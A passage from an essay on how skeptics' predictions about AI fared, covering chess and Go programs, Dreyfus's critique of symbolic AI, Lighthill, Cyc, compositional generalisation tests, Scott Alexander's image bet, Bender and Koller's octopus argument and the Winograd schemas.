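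Davis defended Hofstadter in a more questionable way. He agreed that events had disproved Hofstadter's speculation, but he thought the 1996 match showed that Hofstadter was "profoundly right" about the power to step outside a game and view it from a higher level. Kasparov had used this power to find the machine's weaknesses and win. Davis added that the essential point would remain even if a later program beat people. The claim may well be true, but the match is not evidence for it if a human defeat would not have counted against it.

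### Why Go was harder

After chess, some people looked to Go as the next test. In 1996, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo suggested it as a possible "new arbitrary measure". In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but there are many more places to move.

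A game's branching factor is the average number of legal moves in a position. If it is b, a program that looks n moves ahead faces about bⁿ sequences of moves. Papert's figure of 7 is adequate for checkers. The usual figures are about 35 for chess, slightly above Papert's chess figure, and about 250 for Go.

| Moves ahead | Checkers (b = 7) | Chess (b = 35) | Go (b = 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 1,225 | 62,500 |
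| 4 | 2,401 | 1.5 million | 3.9 billion |
| 8 | 5.8 million | 2.3 trillion | 15 quintillion |

A machine examining 200 million positions a second would need about three hours to search every line of play eight moves deep in chess, and about 2,400 years in Go. Chess programs save most of that work with alpha-beta pruning, which drops a line as soon as it is clear that one of the players would avoid it. At best, pruning lets a program search about twice as deep with the same amount of work. Go programs can use it too, but Go has more legal moves per turn, so each extra move of depth still adds far more work than in chess.

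Measured by the number of possible move sequences, Go is further from chess than chess is from checkers. Chess has about 390,000 times as many eight-move sequences as checkers, and Go has nearly seven million times as many as chess. Dreyfus drew his boundary between checkers and chess and put Go on the same side as chess. If he drew it there because of exponential growth, he had an equally good reason to draw another between chess and Go.

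Go was difficult for programs not only because of the number of moves but also because its positions are hard to evaluate. A search has to stop somewhere, and the program must then estimate who is ahead. In chess, adding up the values of the remaining pieces gives a crude but useful estimate. Go has no equally simple method, because all the stones are alike and whether a group is strong or already lost may depend on fighting that will not be settled for another fifty moves. Programs of the 1990s evaluated positions badly. In 1998 Martin Müller, a Go researcher and strong amateur player, gave one of the best programs 29 free stones at the start and still won.

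A New York Times article of July 1997, a few weeks after Deep Blue's victory, included two forecasts about Go, one about timing and one about method. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a keen Go player, thought it might be "a hundred years" or even longer before a computer beat people at Go. David Fotland, an engineer who had written the program that later lost to Müller, considered brute-force search worthless for Go and thought that a program would have to recognise patterns, as human players do.

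Go programs improved greatly from 2006, when the French programmer Rémi Coulom introduced a technique now called Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, the program plays the game out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counts how often each side wins. It then spends more time on the moves that have done well so far. This avoids having to evaluate unfinished positions, since the winner is obvious at the end of a game. In March 2014 Coulom's program Crazy Stone, with a head start of four stones, beat the professional Norimoto Yoda. Asked when a machine would win without a head start, Coulom said "maybe ten years", and added that he did not like making predictions.

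### AlphaGo

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in less than two years. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

AlphaGo combined search with neural networks. DeepMind trained one network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players to suggest moves such players might make, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. A second network estimated from the board position which side would win. The search mainly followed moves suggested by the first network and used the second to help evaluate the resulting positions. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

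The timelines were badly wrong. Hut suggested a hundred years, but it took less than nineteen, and Coulom, who knew the programs as well as anyone, overestimated the time by a factor of about five. Fotland's claim about method held up. No program beat the top professionals by brute force, and AlphaGo, which did beat them, had learned to recognise patterns, although amateurs later found strategies that exploited gaps in what similar programs had learned. But Fotland's claim needs qualifying, because both Crazy Stone and AlphaGo depended on a more selective kind of search.

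Fotland said a winning Go program would need skill at recognising patterns on the board. That was much less demanding than Hofstadter's requirement for chess, a general intelligence that might prefer to discuss poetry. Like the chess programs before it, AlphaGo won without general intelligence.

In his 1965 classification, Dreyfus listed the procedure suited to chess and Go as "global intuition and detailed counting out", which is a fair rough description of AlphaGo's networks and search. He wrongly thought that a digital computer could supply only the counting.

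### The AI effect

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, observed in 1979 that whenever someone got a computer to do something clever, critics would say that it was not really thinking. People now call this the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had made a similar point around 1970, when he said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Papert had already joked in 1968 about a principle of "modus post ponens", which lets a critic always put off the conclusion by demanding one more proof.

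The AI effect is a pattern in how people react, and it does not show that they are wrong. It was reasonable to think that champion chess might need general intelligence until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in their 1997 match, but anyone who still believed it after that would have been ignoring the evidence. Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, before Kasparov lost a match: "I used to think chess required thought." He compared playing chess without deep thinking to flying without flapping wings. A year later, McDermott used the same comparison for the opposite purpose, writing that to say Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying that an aeroplane doesn't really fly.

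McDermott agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent, but his reason was that it was too narrow. That objection would not apply to a machine that could do many different things. Other commentators said that Deep Blue only searched "blindly" through moves without understanding them. McDermott replied that the workings of any intelligent machine will look blind once someone spells them out, as the workings of single brain cells presumably do. A critic who relies on blindness can therefore dismiss every future machine in advance, whatever it can do.

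The four questions for a capability claim help show whether a skeptic learned from a failed prediction or rescued the theory behind it. Hut's forecast named a period, and many programmers hoped to beat it, but it didn't follow from a hard core that he went on to defend. The forecast failed, and there was no later revision to judge. Dreyfus's claim about chess did follow from his theory, and optimists such as Simon had publicly predicted the opposite. But Dreyfus set no date or standard of play, so he could deny that Mac Hack was a real exception.

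Hofstadter's case is harder to judge. His speculation ruled out a definite outcome, and he openly gave it up when Deep Blue proved it wrong. In 1979 he had counted chess as a creative pursuit alongside music and literature. In 1996, according to The Spokesman-Review, he held that chess was not as lofty as these, because music and writing "require a soul". His earlier view had already put them out of reach of a narrow machine, so the revised view rules out nothing new. It makes an exception for chess, much as Lakatos's physicist did for seventeen anomalous bodies. Papert's second horn also applies, because if Hofstadter's sense of what a task requires misled him about chess, he needed another reason to trust it about music.

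Hofstadter could have made his distinction testable by saying which musical tasks a narrow program would still fail at, and until when. In the same article, John Searle argued that chess is trivial because both players have perfect information and every position has a best move, which is not true of football or war. Unlike Hofstadter's distinction, Searle's has a clear consequence for Go. Both players have perfect information in Go too, so a machine's victory should not have surprised anyone who accepted his reason for dismissing chess.

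## Was Dreyfus right about symbolic AI?

Dreyfus was more accurate outside board games. Chess was only one of his examples in 1965, and his larger claim was that no digital computer could reach everyday understanding by following explicit facts and rules. Symbolic AI tried to do this and stalled. Few skeptical predictions have a stronger case for having come true, but Dreyfus made several claims, and some have held up better than others.

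### Simon's four forecasts

Simon's forecast about chess was one of four. In a talk in 1957, which Dreyfus quoted at the start of *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Simon announced that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create". He predicted that within ten years:

- a digital computer would be world chess champion;
- a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
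- a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

The ten years ended in November 1967, and none of the four predictions had come true. Other researchers made similarly rash predictions at the time. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years. Another researcher said in 1957 that a device able to read a whole page at a glance was about two years away.

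According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT when his students told him that the computer had made the theories in his courses obsolete. His brother Stuart worked for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus to evaluate its AI programme. Dreyfus compared the field to alchemy. The alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what seemed to be dirt, and after that success they spent centuries trying to make gold by the same methods.

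### Why rules would run out

Dreyfus's argument was about what he called non-formal activities, such as using ordinary language, solving everyday problems and recognising things that vary in appearance. In these activities, nobody says in advance which facts matter.

Dreyfus's example was betting on a horse race. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, its past performance and the jockey, and Dreyfus granted that a program given these facts might beat the average handicapper. But the result may depend on the horse's allergy to goldenrod, or on a fight between the jockey and the owner. There is no end to the facts that could matter, so a program that tries to check them all never finishes, and one that leaves some out will sometimes miss the one that decides the race. Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem because such facts stay at the edge of awareness until they become relevant.

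A programmer could add a second program to decide which facts are essential. That program would require its own way of deciding, and so on without end unless the programmer steps in. Dreyfus thought that needs stop this regress in people. A need often starts as a vague dissatisfaction and becomes definite only when something relieves it.

He also found that interpreting language is circular, because a word's meaning depends on its context, which includes other words whose meanings depend on their context. People can leave all the meanings a little vague and make them only as precise as the situation requires, but a program that has to give every word an exact meaning cannot settle one until it has settled the others.

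These arguments are stronger against the programs of 1965 than against computers in general. Human bettors overlook allergies too, so a program only has to miss the deciding fact less often than they do. The circle isn't necessarily fatal either. Computers routinely start with rough guesses and correct them together to solve sets of equations in which every unknown depends on the others. At most, Dreyfus had shown that people who write down facts and rules one at a time will struggle to cover everyday life. He concluded much more than that, listing "None" in his table of intelligent activities as the kind of program suited to non-formal ones.

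Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle get around his objections by simulating the brain, if the brain obeys the laws of physics. But he thought this was useless in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. Neural networks later took a much simpler approach, copying little more from the brain than the idea that learning changes the strength of connections.

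### The stall, and Lighthill's different reason

Dreyfus later called symbolic AI's early work impressive. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU responded to English-like commands by moving simulated blocks, and researchers hoped to extend and combine such "micro-worlds" into something like the real world. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, announced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". Then researchers tried to write programs that could understand children's stories. The programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old, and nobody knew how to supply it. In 1982 Minsky told a reporter that AI was "one of the hardest" problems science had ever undertaken.

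The British applied mathematician James Lighthill had meanwhile reached a similar forecast by another argument. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked Lighthill, who was at Cambridge, for an outsider's opinion of AI, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments from four other scientists. Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between the two, mainly building general-purpose robots. He saw respectable progress in automation and in the models, though less than people had expected, and was most disappointed by the bridge.

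His reason was combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in possibilities that keeps programs from searching every line of play in chess or Go, or every sequence of actions a robot could take. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he concluded that general methods soon become impractical and that programmers have to supply detailed shortcuts for each problem. He expected researchers to abandon the bridge category within 25 years.

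British funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointed out that Lighthill mentioned many authors but cited no specific papers. Lighthill's forecast did poorly, since Britain started a major AI effort again after 1982 and researchers in many countries were still building general-purpose robots in 1998.

The stall counts against Simon, but it doesn't favour Dreyfus's explanation over Lighthill's, because both lead to much the same prediction. It is also consistent with Papert's suggestion that the computers were simply too small. Lighthill blamed combinatorial explosion, a shortage of computing time that faster machines and better shortcuts can relieve. Dreyfus's difficulty would remain even on an infinitely fast machine, because nobody could list the facts for it to search.

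### Did Dreyfus's position predict the stall?

In the introduction to the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus described symbolic AI as degenerating in Lakatos's sense. He claimed that the stages of his critique added up to a coherent position that "predicted and explained" the degeneration.

He had developed that position over more than twenty years. In 1965 he argued that people's sense of what is relevant depends on the whole situation. By the 1979 edition he was saying that common sense is know-how, a skill for dealing with things and people, which nobody could turn into a system of beliefs. In *Mind Over Machine* (1986) he added his brother's account of how people acquire skills. A beginner at chess follows rules about material and control of the centre, while a grandmaster just sees the move. Dreyfus wrote that insisting the expert must still be following the rules unconsciously is like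 claiming that cyclists ride on invisible training wheels. Finally, the success of neural networks suggested how a machine could have a skill without rules.

Only the part of Dreyfus's argument about relevance was in print before symbolic AI ran into trouble with children's stories. He can therefore be said to have predicted the stall only in the 1965 version, though his finished position did explain it.

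Dreyfus admitted that some of the later additions were makeshift. Newell and Simon had defended the symbolic approach partly by arguing that nobody had a specific rival hypothesis about how intelligence works. Dreyfus and his brother replied in 1986 that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations. Dreyfus later called this "somewhat vague and implausible", and they dropped it when neural networks came back into fashion. He had not predicted this revival, and compared himself to Charlie Chaplin in *Modern Times*, climbing out of a manhole with a red flag just as a crowd of revolutionaries comes past.

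The 1965 prediction still deserves credit, though not all of it was novel. Simon and Gelernter had publicly forecast the opposite, but other researchers were less hopeful. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, recalled that his 1958 plan for programs with common sense had seemed hard to carry out from the start. But he wrote this after the stall, when earlier doubts were easy to remember, and a plan can seem hard without seeming likely to fail. On machine translation, Dreyfus was mostly repeating the specialists. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on it in ten years, and Anthony Oettinger, who had produced the first mechanical dictionary, was already calling the outlook "grim".

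Dreyfus's more surprising prediction was about which tasks would be hard. He expected digital computers to do well at logic and at reading typed pages, and to fail at things that children do without effort. A critic who merely thought Simon too hopeful had no reason to expect this pattern. Philosophers of the time were debating whether machines could love or make moral choices, and assumed that simpler feats like reading sentences and recognising patterns were already within reach. Dreyfus's prediction was roughly right until the 1980s. By 1972 Lighthill could list effective programs for working out the structure of chemicals from laboratory data, while no program could follow a simple story.

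The pattern also followed from Dreyfus's core argument. He expected machines to fail where nobody can say in advance which facts are relevant, and they did. He was wrong about chess, but he had to stretch the argument to cover it, because chess has exact rules and a complete list of pieces.

### Cyc and the end of the century

Dreyfus made his most clearly defined forecast in 1992, when Douglas Lenat was about halfway through Cyc. This ten-year project aimed to write down the knowledge that everybody has but encyclopedias leave out, such as the fact that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is there too. Lenat wanted Cyc to understand articles and learn from them, and he gave the project a 60 percent chance of success.

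One of his examples was "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." A reader takes "it" to be the dog, but if the second sentence were "She smashed it," "it" would be the window. Lenat thought a program could work this out from enough facts. Dreyfus thought people do it by imagining themselves in Mary's place. Dreyfus added that a store of facts becomes slower to search as it grows, whereas people who know more about a situation find what is relevant more easily. Lenat planned to add knowledge about how to search, but Dreyfus dismissed this as more facts to search through.

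Dreyfus wrote that the dream of intelligence built on such representations would very likely "be over by the end of the century". This prediction passes the test of novelty, because Lenat had publicly given better than even odds of success, and its date made it easy to check. It held up. Cyc survived as a commercial product, and its staff kept adding to it for decades, but it never became able to educate itself by reading. By 2000 few researchers still expected general intelligence to come from handwritten rules, though such rules remain useful in tax software, for example.

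Cyc's failure is better evidence for Dreyfus's explanation than the stall of the 1970s is, because Lenat had tested the obvious alternative explanation, that earlier teams had not written down enough. But it doesn't rule out Lighthill's explanation, because Lenat admitted that search programs tend to slow down as they acquire more facts, often explosively.

### The 1996 exchange

In 1996 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published five reviews of the 1992 edition, including one by McCarthy, with a response from Dreyfus. Strom and Darden (1996), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Degenerating Program?*, devoted twenty pages to the book. Their title refers to AI as a whole, but Dreyfus had called only symbolic AI degenerating. The distinction affects the answer because AI as a whole also included neural networks, a growing alternative to the symbolic approach.

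For symbolic AI, the result of Lakatos's test depends on what the revisions predicted. Researchers who built micro-worlds expected to be able to extend them to the real world, and Lenat expected that a large enough store of facts would let a program learn by reading. These were new predictions, and both failed. As a route to general intelligence, symbolic AI was degenerating in the same way as Le Verrier's search for Vulcan, because its supporters kept making testable proposals that didn't work out. Narrower symbolic programs, including Deep Blue, did succeed later.

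The sociologist Harry Collins granted that Dreyfus's predictions were sound but not the theory behind them. Collins (1996), in *Embedded or embodied?*, found three faults in it:

- Dreyfus examined culture and social life critically but took science and mathematics at face value, which led him to draw too sharp a line between formal and informal knowledge.
- He moved from the failure of computers as a group to the impossibility of any computer succeeding.
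- He overlooked how much computers can do when their users make up for what they lack.

The second fault is the most damaging for a forecaster. Dreyfus had observed only one kind of program, so he had little evidence about machines built on a different principle. Collins also wanted researchers to ask whether a machine could be socialised, a question that Dreyfus's emphasis on the body tends to draw attention away from.

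### Neural networks and their "chance to fail"

Dreyfus welcomed neural networks as an answer to symbolic AI, but he predicted that they would probably disappoint too. He said the approach was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail".

Dreyfus illustrated his reason with a story about the US army. Researchers trained a network to tell photographs of a forest with tanks from ones of the same forest without them. It did well, even on pictures from the original set that it had not seen before, but it failed on a new set. Somebody then noticed that the original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. He gave no source for the story, which may be a legend, but networks do make this kind of mistake.

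Any set of examples fits many generalisations, and people pick the sensible one because they already share an understanding of the world. Dreyfus thought this left network designers with a dilemma:

1. If the designer builds in limits on what the network can learn, the network has only the designer's intelligence and cannot adapt to a context that the designer did not foresee.
2. If the designer builds in no limits, nobody can count on the network to generalise as a person would.

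Dreyfus suggested that a network might need the size, layout and initial connections of a human brain to escape this problem. He also thought that whoever picks the training examples supplies most of the intelligence, which made the networks' ability to learn "almost illusory".

This forecast failed. Networks that look nothing like a brain, and that start with very little built-in knowledge of their tasks, now recognise varied images, translate, and answer questions on subjects their designers never considered. For most of their training, language models don't need a person to mark the right answer, because it is the next word in the text, though people did write the text.

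Dreyfus seems to have underestimated what a large and varied set of examples can do. Photographs of tanks in all weathers would have made shadows useless as a clue, so examples can narrow down the possible generalisations without the designer having to know which one is right. The weaker claim that networks will not generalise exactly as people do has survived, and their odd mistakes with slightly altered images support it, but this difference is far from a failure to generalise.

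He hedged the forecast with "it looks likely" and set no date, but it was otherwise a fair test of his theory. It followed from the same idea about relevance that he had used successfully against symbolic AI, and by his own account network researchers were more optimistic than anyone in AI had been since the 1960s.

Dreyfus was more hopeful about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. One such program reached the level of a good tournament backgammon player after playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Dreyfus thought this resembled the way people acquire skills. To match human experts, though, such programs would have to handle far more situations than they had encountered in training, and he saw no way to achieve that with the knowledge of the time. AlphaGo later achieved it in Go, which shows that Dreyfus had identified a promising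 method but misjudged its potential.

### Rules, computers and bodies

Much of the disagreement over whether Dreyfus was right comes from running together three claims about what common sense requires.

Dreyfus claimed that nobody can write common sense down as facts and rules. This claim has held up against determined attempts, above all Lenat's. A defender of symbolic AI could reply that a trained network has found the rules for itself. Dreyfus proposed testing this by training several networks on the same task from different starting points. If the same high-level features turned up in all of them, there might be a theory of the task after all. Researchers had looked for such features in NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud, and found no consistent ones. NETtalk was only one small network, so the result did not settle much.

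In the 1960s Dreyfus also claimed that no digital computer could manage the non-formal activities. He was still defending a claim that broad after the first edition of his book came out in 1972, when he wrote to the New York Review of Books in support of "my claim that computers can't be clever". Neural networks running on digital computers have refuted the broad claim, but not the narrower one he had adopted by 1992.

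The third claim is that common sense depends on having a body and needs. In 1965 Dreyfus mentioned the role of the body only in a footnote, as a view he would not defend there, but by 1992 it was central. A television programme had cited the case of Madeleine against him. She was a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, blind from birth and unable to use her hands to read braille, but she had learned a great deal from books that people read to her. Dreyfus answered that she still had a body, feelings and long practice in dealing with people, and that these might be necessary for learning common sense even from books.

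It was a reasonable answer, and it made Madeleine a poor test case. A language model is a better one because it has no body or needs, yet it can easily work out what Mary smashed. A follower of Dreyfus can say that the model gets its common sense from writers who had bodies. That may be true, but it is more than an ad hoc rescue only if the follower also names tasks that a model can never do with common sense acquired this way.

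Dreyfus's claim about rules could be true even if his claim about bodies is false. If a machine without a body can acquire common sense, Lenat's rules must have failed for some reason other than the lack of a body. Dreyfus quoted a possible reason at the front of both his 1965 paper and his 1992 book, where Pascal writes that the principles behind everyday judgement are "so fine and so numerous" that people can hardly spell them out. A large neural network stores what it has learned in billions of connection strengths, which nobody has to write down.

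## What became of the claims that language models cannot handle meaning?

Dreyfus's objection to handwritten rules didn't apply to neural networks, but two other families of skeptics objected to the networks. The symbolic family doubted that a network could combine familiar parts in new ways. The other family, which includes Bender and Koller, doubted that any system could learn what words mean from text alone. Both families mix claims about behaviour, which tests can refute, with claims about what produces it, which are much harder to refute.

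### Systematicity and the SCAN test

Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of John and Mary illustrates what they called systematicity, the ability to recombine the parts of a thought. A mind that builds thoughts from symbols by rule has this ability automatically, but they argued that a neural network could just as well learn to think that John loves Mary and never that Mary loves John. Finding a systematic network would not refute this argument. They could answer that the network might easily not have been systematic, so networks still would not explain why people always are. Many later researchers tested a stronger claim, which *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) attributes to Fodor and Pylyshyn, that neural networks cannot generalise in this way at all. Decades of experiments on this claim were inconclusive.

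Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni designed a cleaner test. In *Generalization without systematicity* (2017) they trained networks on SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands in a tiny artificial language, each paired with the actions it calls for. "Walk twice", for instance, means WALK WALK. They kept back some commands for testing, and the choice of commands made an enormous difference:

| Commands kept back | Best accuracy |
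|---|---|
| A random sample | 99.8% |
| Those that need more actions than any command in training | 20.8% |
| Those that combine "jump" with other words, after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

In the "jump" test, a network trained on "walk twice", "run twice" and "jump" rarely carried out "jump twice" correctly. When Lake and Baroni left combinations with "turn left" out of training in the same way, the networks scored about 90 percent, because other commands, such as "walk left", also involve turning left.

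Researchers disagreed about how much the failure with "jump" showed. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that the networks had learned a pattern that was in the training data, where "jump" never combines with anything. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Loula, Baroni and Lake tried a fairer test, with phrases like "jump around right" whose words the networks had already seen in other combinations. The networks generalised considerably more, but still not by rule. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a different type of network did better on SCAN, but its errors were unsystematic, so it had not fully learned any rule either.

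Lake and Baroni had written only that this ability was "still beyond the grasp" of the best networks, and hoped somebody would build networks that had it. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a language model 14 worked examples of how to break a command into smaller ones, and it got at least 99 percent of SCAN right, including the longer commands. In 2023 Lake and Baroni themselves reported in *Nature* that an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, could learn to be systematic. After being trained on many small invented languages, it interpreted new nonsense instructions about as well as people did. It also solved the "jump" test, though it still failed when a command needed more actions than those it had been trained on.

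These results refute the bold claim but not Fodor and Pylyshyn's narrower one, since the transformer needed training designed to make it systematic. They also count against Marcus's view that reliable reasoning requires built-in machinery for symbols, because the transformer had none. But this evidence is limited, since SCAN is a toy language and Marcus was talking about reasoning in general.

### Alexander's bet on image composition

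Programs that make pictures from descriptions had a similar weakness. When OpenAI's DALL-E 2 was asked in 2022 for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander expected a slightly better language model to fix most such problems within months. A commenter called Vitor replied that the program lacked "an actual internal world model" and that truly solving the problem might require human-level AI.

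They bet $100, on terms Alexander sets out in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025, the best available image generator would get five prompts, among them a llama with a bell on its tail and a raven with a key in its mouth, and make ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts each produced at least one picture that was right in every detail.

After three months, Alexander claimed to have won the bet with pictures from Google's Imagen, but professional raters accepted the pictures for only one of the five prompts, and he withdrew the claim. DALL-E 3 got two right in January 2024. In late 2024, Imagen 3 got three right by Alexander's count, or four according to *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*. On the final day of the bet, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five right, and the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, ruled for Alexander.

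Vitor had made a prediction with a date, exact terms and an opponent, which few skeptics or optimists do, and it failed. Alexander was wrong too, since he had hoped for a fix within months. The terms were lenient, because a generator could pass with one correct picture in ten on three of the five prompts. When Alexander then asked 4o for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key, it still made mistakes. He suggested that the program had run out of something like working memory, and that it would succeed once it could plan a picture in stages. His suggestion needs testing as much as any skeptic's excuse, and he offered to bet on it.

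### The octopus and its exemptions

Bender and Koller's objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) would apply even to a model that combined words perfectly. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. That intention is about something outside language. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text, and conclude that it cannot learn how expressions relate to intentions because its training data contain only the expressions.

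In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but learns to predict B's replies from patterns in the messages. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only repeat the sort of praise B used to give. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with real bears or sticks.

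Bender and Koller's octopus, unlike the man in Searle's Chinese Room, does not give perfect answers. They held that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". This predicts how such a system will behave, but whenever one passes a test, a defender can say that the test was not sensitive enough. *To Dissect an Octopus* argues that the scenarios only illustrate the argument and were never a test of whether a system understands.

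The paper's appendices are more exact. Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and printed the first five continuations. One continuation was advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another began with "#YouCanDoIt". They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that the arithmetic problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

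That prediction had failed before they presented it at a conference in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had published results for GPT-3, a much larger model that had also learned only by predicting text. With a few solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got all of its two-digit additions right. Bender and Koller can still say that it adds without knowing what numbers are, but they had chosen addition because they thought it required connecting language to an external world, in this case "the world of arithmetic".

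From the start, the paper's argument excluded models that also learn from photographs, from interaction with people, or from text that people have labelled, for instance to mark whether one sentence follows from another. These exemptions are therefore not ad hoc. Most current chatbots have had some training of this kind, so a chatbot that gives good advice about bears does not contradict the paper.

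Bender and Koller allowed an exception that threatens their argument itself. They argued that a model trained on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, but never shown a program running, could not learn to execute one. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller granted that a model might learn what Java means from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them. Ordinary text is full of similar clues, such as worked sums and descriptions of pictures, and GPT-3 learned to add without anyone equipping it to look for them. If such clues count as more than form, hardly any real collection of text is pure form, and the argument applies mainly to thought experiments such as Bender and Koller's octopus. Ohmer, Bruno and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*,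 cite several researchers who either reject the argument or hold that the training of at least some language models goes beyond form.

Bender and Koller also discussed programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. They wrote that if these programs came to match those trained on translations, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion. In the next sentence they explained this away in advance, saying the result would instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding.

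In her encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) still holds that chatbots are "only manipulating linguistic form". The emphasis has moved from tests that a model would fail to what passing a test proves. Bender argues that people who credit models with capabilities are extrapolating from finite benchmarks, and that their claims lack support until they have a theory of how the system gets its answers. She offers the alternative hypothesis that a model keeps producing likely next words and observers mistake this for reasoning, but as stated, this hypothesis is compatible with any test score.

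Bender comes closer to stating a limit on behaviour in a footnote about pronouns. A translator into French must know whom "they" refers to. Bender allows that patterns in text can approximate the right choice, but she holds that making it "in the general case" takes understanding and social knowledge. She does not say how many mistakes to expect, or in which sentences.

### How the Winograd schemas fell

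Bender's footnote uses an example from Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU. In one version of a sentence from his 1972 thesis, city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and in the other, because "they" advocated violence. Changing the verb changes whom the pronoun refers to. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines on pairs of sentences like this. In his best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because "it" is too large. "It" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", it refers to the suitcase.

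*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains why the test seemed safe from statistical tricks. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random. A program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun would be right about one sentence and wrong about the other, so it would score 50 percent on average. The same goes for any clue that doesn't involve the word that changes between the two sentences. The rules also excluded pairs in which that word obviously belongs with one of the nouns. For example, they ruled out a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Solving the remaining pairs seemed to require knowing, for example, how objects fit into containers.

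In a 2016 contest, the best of six programs scored 58 percent on a set of related pronoun problems. In May 2019 a language model scored 72.5 percent on the standard set of schemas, and by November another had reached 90.1 percent, compared with about 95 percent for people.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include Marcus and some of the test's creators, admit that the result went against "our expectations and predictions" and conclude that the test was never an adequate measure of common sense. They had some evidence for this. Simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set, and when Yanai Elazar and colleagues used stricter scoring and corrected for leaks from the training data, the models' scores dropped significantly. But Elazar's team studied models with extra training on labelled examples, and Kocijan and colleagues note that this analysis does not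 cover newer models that succeed without such training. By 2022 Davis himself was confident that GPT-3 would do well on Winograd schemas, as he mentions in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*.

Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without solving understanding. He made this objection years before any program succeeded, so in his case it is not an ad hoc rescue. But he was only partly right. He expected engineers to invent tricks for this one kind of sentence, whereas the programs that succeeded grew out of general language models, which were also improving at many other tasks.

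The test's creators changed their view of it only after AI systems had passed it. They did suggest tasks that might measure common sense better, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Chatbots now routinely do both, though they make mistakes. Anyone who still denies that chatbots have common sense should say which of those mistakes show that they lack it.

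### Cranberry juice and a moving table

Marcus and Davis had meanwhile collected more open-ended failures. In August 2020 they had a colleague run 157 tests on GPT-3, some of them near duplicates. In one, you pour a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is wider than the doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to saw the door in half. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) found major problems in every kind of reasoning they tested. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but call these numbers "essentially meaningless" because they had tried the prompts on a game that ran on GPT-3 and dropped those it handled sensibly.

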